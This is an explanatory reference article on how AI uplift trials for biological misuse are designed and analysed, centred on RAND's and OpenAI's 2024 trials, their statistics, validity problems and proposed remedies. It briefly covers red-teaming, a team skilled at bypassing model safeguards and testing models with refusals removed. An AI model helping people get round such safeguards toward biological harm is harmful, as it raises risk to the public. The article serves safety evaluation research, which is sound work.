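# Methodological weaknesses of AI uplift studies for biological and other misuse risks

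## What is an uplift study, and what did the two 2024 trials find?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without one. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work and customer service, and also on misuse, where they test whether an AI system would help someone do serious harm, for instance by planning a biological attack. Governments and AI companies increasingly use the results to help decide how to regulate or release a model. The RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, each published an early trial on biological attacks in January 2024. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect, which many readers found reassuring.

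### Why researchers test people as well as models

Testing a model by itself is quicker and cheaper than running an uplift study. A developer can put a fixed set of questions to the model and mark the answers (a benchmark), or ask experts to coax harmful material out of it (red-teaming). Both methods can show that a model gives dangerous-looking answers, but not how much those answers matter, because a search engine may return the same material in a few minutes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called the relevant quantity *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complained that red-team reports still rarely included existing tools as a baseline.

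A 2023 exercise had this gap. Emily Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students with no scientific training to use chatbots to find out how someone might plan and carry out a biological attack. They concluded that large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would make pandemic-class agents accessible to people with little laboratory training. But Peppin, Reuel and colleagues pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that no group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise cannot show whether the students learned more from the chatbots than they would have from an afternoon of searching.

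Human participants also matter because a test of the model alone doesn't show how people interact with it. A person can rephrase a question, notice a mistake and ask a follow-up, and so may get more out of a model than a fixed list of questions would. A person can also believe a wrong answer or spend hours checking a right one.

The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, which the field borrowed from medicine. Researchers assign participants by lot. Some get the AI system as well as the internet; the rest, the control group, usually get only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who do not: they may be keener, or more skilled to begin with. When chance decides, such differences tend to even out between the groups, and a gap in scores too wide for luck to explain points to the AI system as its cause. In its simplest form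 the calculation is a subtraction:

uplift = average score with AI − average score without AI

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the score with AI divided by the score without it, so 1 means no improvement and 5 means a fivefold improvement. Ratios can be compared across tasks with different units. If the control group scores zero, the ratio has no finite value, and they propose treating that case as a warning that people have gained an ability they previously lacked. Both 2024 trials reported differences on rating scales. A ratio would mean little there, because the bottom of a scale that starts at 1 does not represent zero ability.

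Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name "human uplift study" a misnomer, because some trials find that access to AI does not improve performance. Institutions also use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers have applied the term to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors.

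### RAND's trial

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked whether the language models available in summer 2023 made attack plans more workable than the internet alone did. They wrote four scenarios, each with its own attacker, aims and resources, and formed 12 main teams of three researchers who played the attackers. The recommended mix was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a model labelled A, and a third also had a model labelled B, so eight teams had a model and four did not. Mouton and colleagues withheld the models' names so that nobody would attribute a result to a particular product.

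Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Eight experts then judged the plans, four on biology and four on security and operations, using a 9-point scale from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After submitting their first scores, the experts met for two days, heard the reasons behind each plan's lowest and highest scores, and scored the plans again.

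The main outcome, which the researchers called viability, combined the two kinds of score through a geometric mean, the square root of their product:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The reason for the choice is that an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both parts gets a viability of 3.0. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other has the same ordinary average but a viability of only 2.2.

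| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Plans from teams with a model scored slightly worse on average than plans from teams without one, 3.30 against 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system made no difference, so chance alone would produce such a gap in nearly two trials out of three. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Neither model's result was close to that threshold when the two were analyzed separately. Model A's teams scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and model B's teams scored 0.56 points below them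 (p = 0.25).

A result that misses the threshold for statistical significance is a null result. It means that chance could explain the result, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If a trial finds a gain of 0.2 points, an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a large effect very unlikely, while an interval from −1.0 to 1.4 means a large effect is still quite possible. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Power rises with the number of participants and falls as their scores vary more.

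RAND's scores varied considerably. The four internet-only teams had the same access to information, yet their plans scored from 2.99 to 4.32, though part of that spread presumably came from differences in scenario difficulty. Model A's team beat the internet-only team by 1.23 points in scenario 4 and lost to it by 1.20 in scenario 3. Differences that large make it hard to tell from an average gap of 0.22 whether model access helped or hurt. Teams with a model scored lower on biology (3.38 against 4.13) and slightly higher on operations (3.38 against 3.06), but again neither difference was significant.

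All 12 plans fell in the lower two-thirds of the scale, which the researchers labelled "untenable" and "problematic". In debriefings, teams with model A complained that it refused many questions and sent them back to the search engine. Model B answered more readily, but some of its users spent so much time checking its answers that they doubted they had gained anything.

The researchers added three more teams, which all worked on scenario 3 with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of the 15 plans. The researchers recruited the third team, whose members were skilled at bypassing a model's safeguards, after seeing the main teams struggle. This team had no background in biology or operations, and its plan received the highest score, 5.24.

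Based on the chat logs, Mouton and colleagues attributed that last score mainly to the team's diligent reading of the academic literature, rather than to expert use of AI. The score is also hard to compare with the others, because the team started and finished late, only four experts marked its plan, and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. If half a point were taken off its 5.24, the plan would drop to second place. None of the three extra teams had an internet-only comparison team of similar people, so their scores don't measure uplift. They do suggest, as the researchers concluded, that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model.

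### OpenAI's trial

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a trial of 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional experience in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with biological materials. The other fifty were at student level, with at least one university course in biology. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned half the people to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Each of the four arms therefore had about 25 people. A total of 100 was typical for the field. Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on 16 uplift studies, and the median study had 110 participants.

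Every participant answered the same five research questions in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions, each about a different agent and process so that the answers could not be combined into a usable whole. OpenAI's participants had one supervised session of up to five hours, while RAND's teams had seven weeks. Most of OpenAI's participants needed about three hours, and only two ran out of time. All participants were trained to use language models, but anyone in the control group who used an AI tool could be disqualified.

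The experts with AI access used a special research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing. The students used the standard version, and some of them spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its safeguards. This makes the two groups hard to compare, because a larger gain among experts could come from their expertise or from the version they used.

Graders followed a detailed marking scheme for each question. One expert scored the answers, a second confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The human graders were blind to whether an answer came from someone with GPT-4. They scored accuracy (whether the answer contained the key steps) and completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry those steps out), each from 1 to 10. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for later steps that depended on it.

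With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher than with the internet alone, and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these gains was statistically significant under OpenAI's test, which corrected for multiple comparisons. Critics soon disputed that correction. The researchers also counted how many people scored 8 or more for accuracy, a level they treated as a possible cause for concern. The count was higher with GPT-4 on almost every question, but not significantly.

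The gain in completeness is the less convincing of the two. OpenAI noted that language models write at length, while people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find, so part of the gain may reflect longer answers rather than better knowledge. But some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, which would lower the measured gain. The remaining measures showed no benefit. Originality scores were low throughout, and GPT-4 did not save time or make the questions feel easier.

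### What the two teams concluded

RAND's headline finding was that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models as assistants. The data fit a more cautious statement near the end of the same report much better. There, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not measured how far the task exceeded the models' capability, and they acknowledged that the small sample might explain the lack of statistical significance. They also acknowledged that the participants might have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, and that the design might have kept any team from producing a workable plan. Either problem, they wrote, would yield a null result even if the models posed a real threat.

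OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the finding was not large enough to be conclusive. These statements are in tension, because "at most" sets an upper limit on the effect and a null result does not establish one. Readers would need the upper end of a confidence interval for that. Elsewhere, however, OpenAI wrote that the version of GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. It gave several possible reasons why its result differed from RAND's, including its use of that version, the larger sample and the different scoring. It also acknowledged that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects, that nobody had established how much uplift would be dangerous, and that finding information falls far short of making a weapon.

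Matthew Walsh (2024) made a similar point about both trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND had announced in a press release that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because RAND's trial covered only planning. OpenAI's trial covered only the search for information. Other readers gave such limits little attention. Within weeks of publication, Kapoor and colleagues cited the two trials together as evidence that language models do not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. By the end of the year, Peppin and colleagues had concluded that the models then publicly available did not meaningfully raise the risk compared with the internet, though they also called the research immature and its methods limited.

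The two trials' findings are limited to models from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the early uplift studies as small and quickly outdated, and cites a later one in which models without safeguards gave substantial help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) again used an internet-only control group and found that access to newer models raised non-experts' scores on one biology test about fourfold.

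## How large an effect could the 2024 trials have missed, and how can trials be made more sensitive?

A null result is reassuring only if the trial would probably have detected an effect large enough to worry about. RAND's trial had 12 main teams and OpenAI's had about 25 people in each arm, so both could easily have missed a moderate gain. More participants would make trials more sensitive, but sensitivity also depends on how much participants differ from one another, what the scoring can detect, and which statistical question the researchers ask.

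### What twelve teams could detect

Mouton and colleagues published p-values but no confidence interval, though one can be calculated from their team scores. Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is cited.

The starting point is the standard error, the typical distance by which chance pushes a measured difference away from the true one. It depends on the number of teams and on the variance of their scores, which is roughly the average squared distance from the group's mean. The variance was 0.99 among the eight teams with a model and 0.34 among the four internet-only teams:

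standard error = √(0.99/8 + 0.34/4) ≈ 0.46

Dividing the measured difference (−0.22) by this standard error, both unrounded, gives −0.49, which matches the test statistic that RAND published. With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.24 standard errors in each direction, from −1.25 to +0.80. The data are therefore consistent with a true loss of more than a point, but also with a gain of 0.8 points on a base of 3.5, an improvement of nearly a quarter. For model A alone, the interval is much wider, from about −1.8 to +2.0. Comparing teams only within the same scenario, to allow for differences in difficulty, gives an interval of −1.3 to +0.9, which is no narrower than the main one.

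RAND wrote that its sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that is the smallest measured difference that would have counted as significant (2.24 × 0.46 ≈ 1.0). If AI access really added 1.0 point, about half of such trials would measure a smaller gain by chance and report a null result. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which RAND's design reaches only for a true gain of about 1.4 points.

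| True gain from AI access, in points on RAND's scale | Chance that a trial like RAND's finds it significant |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 17% |
| 0.8 | about 35% |
| 1.0 | about 50% |
| 1.4 | about 80% |

Mouton and colleagues also estimated that a sample ten times larger would detect a difference of 0.22, which is too optimistic. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with ten times as many teams, a measured difference of 0.22 would still have a p-value of about 0.12. For 0.22 to just reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which tests for both gains and losses, the sample would need to be about 16 times RAND's. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 33 times RAND's sample, or roughly 400 teams and 1,200 people. A trial that large is probably not worth paying for, since a fifth of a point on a 9-point scale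 may not matter.

### Why the scores were so noisy and so low

RAND's three extra teams give some idea of how much scores depended on who was in a team. The two with the highest and lowest scores, 5.24 and 1.25, worked on the same scenario with the same model. The more lenient marking of the top plan would explain only a small part of that four-point gap.

With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team could change the result. The team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and the researchers suspected that it had underperformed. One more point for that team would have raised the internet-only average by 0.25, more than the measured difference between the groups.

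Much of this variation had nothing to do with AI. Some teams aimed lower because they thought their objective was out of reach, and some had clashing deadlines or knew less of the relevant research. To reduce the variation, RAND proposed giving every team the same background information, more specific guidance and perhaps the beginnings of a plan. This could make trials much more sensitive, because the required sample grows with the square of the spread between teams. Halving the spread would help as much as quadrupling the number of teams.

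The drawback of making teams alike is that real attackers vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a method that keeps this variety, in which researchers measure each participant's skill beforehand, randomise within groups of similar skill, and adjust for the earlier score in the analysis. If the earlier score correlates at 0.7 with the final score, the adjustment cuts the required sample by about half.

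The scores were also low, with no plan in the "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7. When nearly everyone scores near the bottom, researchers have trouble telling the groups apart, which is called a floor effect. RAND's floor effect was partial, since the main teams' scores still ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. But comparing the number of satisfactory plans reveals little when no group produced any. Even if a model gave each team a one-in-four chance of writing a satisfactory plan, all eight teams would fail about one time in ten.

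OpenAI's marking scheme also pushed scores down because participants who missed an early step lost credit for later steps. Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule is realistic, since an early failure can block everything after it, but it hides partial progress. On four of the five questions, so few people scored 9 or 10 that OpenAI learned nothing useful from analysing those scores.

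When few participants can complete a task, scoring its intermediate steps reveals some of the differences that the final result misses. RAND suggested dividing its two broad criteria into finer ones. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend splitting a laboratory procedure into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing the one before. In their own ten-person pilot, three of the five people with only the internet finished the task within two attempts, with some help from staff, which left little room to measure a benefit from AI. Running a pilot before the main trial can show whether a task is too hard or too easy.

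*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring intermediate steps can provide evidence that completion rates miss. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core laboratory tasks, too few for a sensitive comparison. But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people appear at every step and must pass the early steps to reach the later ones. A statistical model that used each person's furthest step estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which does not establish that it helped them finish.

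### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI's trial had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If none of the effects were real, testing all 50 at the 5% level would still produce two or three false positives on average. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, each comparison needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

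The protection lowers statistical power. With 25 people per arm, an uncorrected one-sided test (one that tests only for a gain) has 80% power to detect a large gain, about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). At the 0.001 threshold, the gain has to be even larger, about 1.2 standard deviations.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this correction is meant for studies in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI's study had one obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and in his view the correction hid a real gain.

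Marcus is right on the main point that a single overall comparison doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. The correction is meant for claims about particular comparisons, such as that GPT-4 helps students with one task. But readers can take a single comparison at face value only if the researchers chose it before seeing the data. OpenAI did not name total accuracy as its primary outcome, and it had four other measures to choose from. Its tests were also one-sided, which halves the p-value of any gain, so the gain in total accuracy might not have been significant in a two-sided test like RAND's. The footnote is best read as suggestive evidence of a gain, which the phrase "not statistically significant" understates.

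Marcus's other statistical arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached the 8-out-of-10 threshold with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens one time in 32. But the five results are not independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If random assignment put a few more of the abler experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. In the extreme case, where the same people succeed at everything, five results provide no more evidence than one. OpenAI avoided this problem by counting how many tasks each person had completed at the threshold and comparing those totals. The difference was not significant, although OpenAI described the effect as moderately large.

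Marcus also pointed to the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. He suggested that experts might be four times more likely to succeed with the model. But if GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have succeeded anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.5 to 33. Marcus also chose this task from five after seeing the results, which is the kind of selection a Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against.

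Marcus's proposal avoids all of this by using a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers register publicly before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines* likewise calls for one primary outcome, fixed in advance, with all other outcomes treated as secondary.

### Missed dangers and rare successes

Researchers usually set a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, accepting a 20% chance of missing a real effect to keep false alarms at 5%. That balance may be sensible when a false alarm means adopting a useless treatment. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a false alarm might delay a product, while a missed effect might lead to wide use of a dangerous model. OpenAI wrote that in this setting "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives".

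*Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that early false positives set bad precedents for a young field. At the same power, this requires about 70% more participants than a threshold of 0.05. Detecting the modest effects that the guidelines advise planning for (0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations) would take roughly 170 to 300 people per arm. The stricter threshold makes sense for claims that AI makes office workers more productive, but in an ordinary misuse trial it would make a real danger harder to report.

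Average scores are also a poor measure of this risk. If a model lifts one person in 50 from a score of 2 to a score of 9 and helps nobody else, the average rises by only 0.14 points, which neither 2024 trial would have detected. Marcus stressed that even one malicious expert who succeeds in making a deadly pathogen would be enough. This is a good reason to report the number of successes as well as average scores, but one success in the AI group does not establish uplift, since one expert in OpenAI's trial reached the formulation threshold with the internet alone.

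Trials need to measure how much AI raises the success rate, which takes many participants when success is rare. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power requires about 2,300 people per arm. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, only three had more than 1,000 participants in total. Larger trials also teach more people something about creating biological threats, which is why OpenAI limited its number of participants.

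### Testing for reassurance

A trial that cannot detect every small effect can still rule out larger ones. Researchers first have to decide how large a gain would matter. *Principles and Guidelines* asks them to set that threshold before the trial and to state the smallest effect the design can detect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard written mainly for tests of models alone. It asks developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and when they chose those scores. For uplift studies, it asks researchers to be clear about what their sample has the statistical power to show.

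Any such threshold is partly a judgment call, but setting it in advance at least stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the result.

Suppose the researchers decide that a gain of 0.5 points on RAND's scale would matter. They could use an ordinary test to check whether the data rule out an effect of zero, or a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a gain of 0.5 or more. The name "non-inferiority" comes from medicine, where the test shows that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Here, the margin limits how much better the AI group may be. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions.

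Under this approach, researchers may report a reassuring result only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin. RAND's upper end was 0.80, so its trial fails with a margin of 0.5 and passes with a margin of 1.0. If AI access made no difference, ruling out a gain of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 80 teams like RAND's. Running 80 teams is expensive, but far more realistic than running the 400 needed to detect a difference of 0.22.

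The larger advantage is that a non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, so having few participants and noisy scores makes that claim harder to report. In an ordinary trial, these weaknesses make a null result more likely, which readers may take as good news. A strict threshold such as 0.005 guards against false reassurance when used in a non-inferiority trial, which removes much of the conflict between the guidelines and OpenAI's concern about false negatives.

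### Evidence besides the p-value

Romero-Severson and colleagues would give up formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies. They argue that participants vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more by recording where people get stuck and how they use the AI system. As a rule of thumb, they consider about 100 people with AI access a reasonable starting point for observing a success that occurs 1% of the time. With 100 people, however, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300. Close observation is valuable for explaining how AI helps or misleads people, but it cannot replace a comparison with a control group.

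RAND, too, based its conclusion on more than the p-value. Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs, interviewed the teams, and found no model output that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. The troubling answers generally repeated material already easy to find online. This evidence deserves weight because it doesn't depend on having many teams. It makes a large undetected benefit from those two models, as those teams used them, less plausible than the confidence interval alone would suggest.

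It has its own limits. One team with model B said it had obtained the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12, so participants' impressions were not a reliable guide to results. The logs also contain only the answers these users could get despite the models' refusals, and RAND did not test any model without safeguards.

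## How well do the tasks, participants and control groups represent a real attack, and how can they be improved?

A trial with thousands of participants can measure an effect precisely without showing how much AI would help a real attacker. If an AI system helps students write better answers about laboratory work, it doesn't follow that it would help a terrorist group do better in a laboratory. Methodologists split this problem into three parts. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a study's tasks, AI access and control group match the real things they stand for. *Internal validity* is the strength of the case that AI access caused the difference between the groups. *External validity* is the degree to which the result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

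Paskov and colleagues used these categories to sort the problems that 16 practitioners described to them in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 uplift studies, six of them on biology. They are valuable because published reports leave out much of what goes wrong, and three of the 16 studies will probably never be published. However, 37 of the 53 people approached did not take part. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company, although AI companies run some of the most influential studies. One co-author, Ella Guest, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 trial. The interviewees' suggested remedies are early proposals, and most still need testing.

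### Tasks that stand in for an attack

Both 2024 trials tested written work and did not require participants to carry anything out. Mouton and colleagues expected execution to be harder than planning. OpenAI came to suspect that information is not the main obstacle, because biological attacks remain rare even though dangerous material was easier to find online than its researchers had expected. Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise argue that an untrained person often lacks skill rather than knowledge.

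Written tasks exaggerate the danger if AI helps only with stages that were not holding attackers back. But they miss any help AI gives in working out why an experiment failed. Small gains can also compound. If an attack needs five independent stages and AI raises the chance of success at each by a fifth, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. OpenAI scored its five stages separately, so its averages cannot show whether gains would multiply in this way.

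Researchers can also test only a few of the routes an attacker might take. One of Paskov's interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. RAND's open-ended scenarios gave teams some freedom. The highest-scoring main team avoided some of the harder biological problems and concentrated on operations, which a fixed list of questions would not have allowed. OpenAI's narrower questions were easier to mark consistently, but OpenAI tested each stage of the process with a single question.

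Some simplifications make an attack look easier than it is. OpenAI's questions told participants which problem to solve next, whereas an attacker has to work that out. Laboratory trials supply a room, equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Participants also don't have to hide from the police or worry that an AI company will notice their questions. If AI doubled laboratory success from 5% to 10%, but only one would-be attacker in 100 could obtain the materials, the overall success rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%. The rate would still double, but the increase would be 0.05 percentage points, compared with 5 in the trial.

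The interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks, so that several organisations could split the cost of writing good ones and cover more routes. They also suggested asking domain experts before a trial what success on a task would imply about the real activity. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure how similar tasks are, and to check whether performance on a safe proxy task predicts performance on related tasks. Their example threshold is that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in that performance, a modest standard that can leave nearly three-quarters unexplained. Researchers can run this check only on tasks they can ethically set, so they must still judge how well results from safe tasks apply to a real attack.

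### Participants who stand in for attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they ask students, biologists and policy researchers to act as attackers. This could bias the results in either direction, because a committed attacker may work for years rather than hours, but may also be less educated, less organised or more frightened of getting caught than a participant. OpenAI required all its participants to pass a criminal background check. Its students were also more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

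Participants' skill with AI is easier to address. The interviewee from an AI company argued that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Both 2024 trials gave participants some preparation, though far less than months of use. RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction to their assistant, and OpenAI ran training with time to practise and ask questions. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day, but very few of its experts did. OpenAI found no link between earlier use and accuracy, but it had too few people at each level of experience to be sure.

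The proposed remedies are to test AI skill at recruitment, train those who need it, and randomise within groups of similar skill. Researchers can then report uplift separately for beginners and experienced users. This matters because readers often use trials to judge both how much people gain from a model today and how much they might gain over the years it remains available. A trial of untrained users measures only the first. Hong and colleagues say their own laboratory trial may also understate what more proficient novices could achieve.

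### Refusals, tools and elicitation

Elicitation, or getting the best performance from a model, depends on the model's settings and tools as well as the user's skill. Each RAND team could use one assigned model, through a custom chat window. One team with model B reported that it sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. OpenAI's students also met refusals. A search for typical refusal wording flagged about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. An automated classifier found a smaller gap, with 28 problem responses among students and 17 among experts. Both counts include some technical errors.

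OpenAI turned off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. Real users can combine tools and switch to another model when the first refuses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* came closer to real use by giving novices access to several models.

Meta provided some of the missing tools when it tested its Llama 3 models. In the study described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Pairs with a model could also use it to search the web, run code and consult hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. The preloaded papers could have inflated uplift, because the internet-only pairs had to find such papers themselves. Meta still found no significant uplift.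 This result is hard to weigh because Meta reported neither the number of pairs nor the size of the difference, only that a power analysis had shown the sample to be sufficient.

Whether a study should remove a model's refusals depends on the decision it will inform. A company releasing a model through its own website needs to know how much the model helps with the safeguards on. Testing a version without refusals would overstate the risk from ordinary users, who would encounter refusals. But if a company lets anyone download and modify a model, or fears that someone will steal it or break its safeguards, the version without refusals gives a better estimate of the risk. Testing both versions within the same group of participants, which OpenAI did not do, would show how much protection the safeguards provide.

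### What counts as "without AI"?

In RAND's trial, the control group used the ordinary internet of 2023. By the time of OpenAI's trial, internet access without AI was already artificial, and OpenAI had to ban its control group from using Google's experimental AI search as well as chatbots. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so people rarely use the internet without AI outside experiments.

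Researchers can compare a new model with no AI, or with the models people already have. The first comparison estimates what AI as a whole has added. The second estimates what releasing one more model would add, which is closer to what a company or regulator has to decide. But the second can hide a large cumulative gain, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model improves performance by 10% over the last, every release looks harmless, yet after eight releases people perform more than twice as well as at the start. The best solution is probably to run both comparisons, with one control group that has no AI and another that has existing models, though this requires more participants. At a minimum, researchers should state exactly which tools the control group had. Paskov's interviewees suggested standard sets of permitted tools for common types of study.

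Any ban on AI also has to work. If some people in the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the AI group does, the measured gain shrinks in proportion:

measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − share of control group using AI)

If a fifth of the control group cheats by using AI, the trial measures only 80% of the true uplift, and researchers need about 56% more participants to have the same chance of detecting it. OpenAI confiscated the experts' phones and had an in-person proctor watch their screens. The students' session was supervised but lacked these measures, and far more of the students were used to working with AI. Cheating could therefore have reduced the students' measured gain, although OpenAI reported no sign that it did.

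Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI sites, record screens, and keep the two groups apart so that they don't share tips. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. But dropping everyone who admits it can create a new bias, because the people who cheat may be the most determined or the ones who were struggling. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and estimate the effect of rule-breaking separately. Rewards for good performance make participants more like motivated attackers, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

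### Changing models, expectations and secrecy

A company can update a model partway through a trial without telling the researchers. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more often than before. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. If participants start at different times, they may effectively test different models. This was a small concern in OpenAI's study, which used a specific dated version of GPT-4 and single sessions, but it is more serious in trials that last weeks or months. Companies can prevent the problem by guaranteeing access to a frozen version for the length of the study.

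Participants also know whether they have AI, whereas patients in a drug trial often don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo. Those with AI may try harder because they expect it to help, or check their work less because they trust it, while those in the control group may lose motivation. Not telling graders who had AI helps prevent biased grading, but it doesn't remove the effects of participants' expectations. Graders may also guess who had AI if the AI-assisted answers are recognisably longer.

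Finally, researchers withhold details that might help attackers. RAND did not name its models, and OpenAI kept most of its questions and marking schemes private. These precautions are reasonable, but companies sometimes omit harmless details too. Peppin and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models without giving the number of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes hold confidential study plans and arrange independent review before data collection begins. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a scheme in which researchers could make stronger causal claims only if others could verify more of their work.

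| Weakness | Likely effect on measured uplift | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Written tasks instead of execution | Unclear | Hands-on proxy tasks, checked against related tasks |
| One route stands for many | Unclear | Shared task libraries |
| Role-players instead of attackers | Unclear | State which attackers the sample represents |
| Little practice with AI | Too low | Train users and group them by AI skill |
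| Refusals or missing tools | Too low for a determined attacker | Add tools and test without safeguards |
| Refusals removed | Too high for ordinary users | Also test the version for release |
| Control group secretly uses AI | Too low | Monitor and restrict devices |
| Control group has no AI, though other models are available | Too high for what a new model adds | Add a control group with existing models |
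| Model changes during the study | Unclear | Freeze the version |
| Participants know their group | Unclear | Blind the graders and record expectations |
| Materials or instructions supplied | Too high for real-world risk | Assess the whole chain of steps |
| No need to avoid detection | Too high for real-world risk | Include monitoring or active defenders |
| Methods kept secret | Unclear | Share them securely with reviewers |

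### The same problems in trials of cyberattacks

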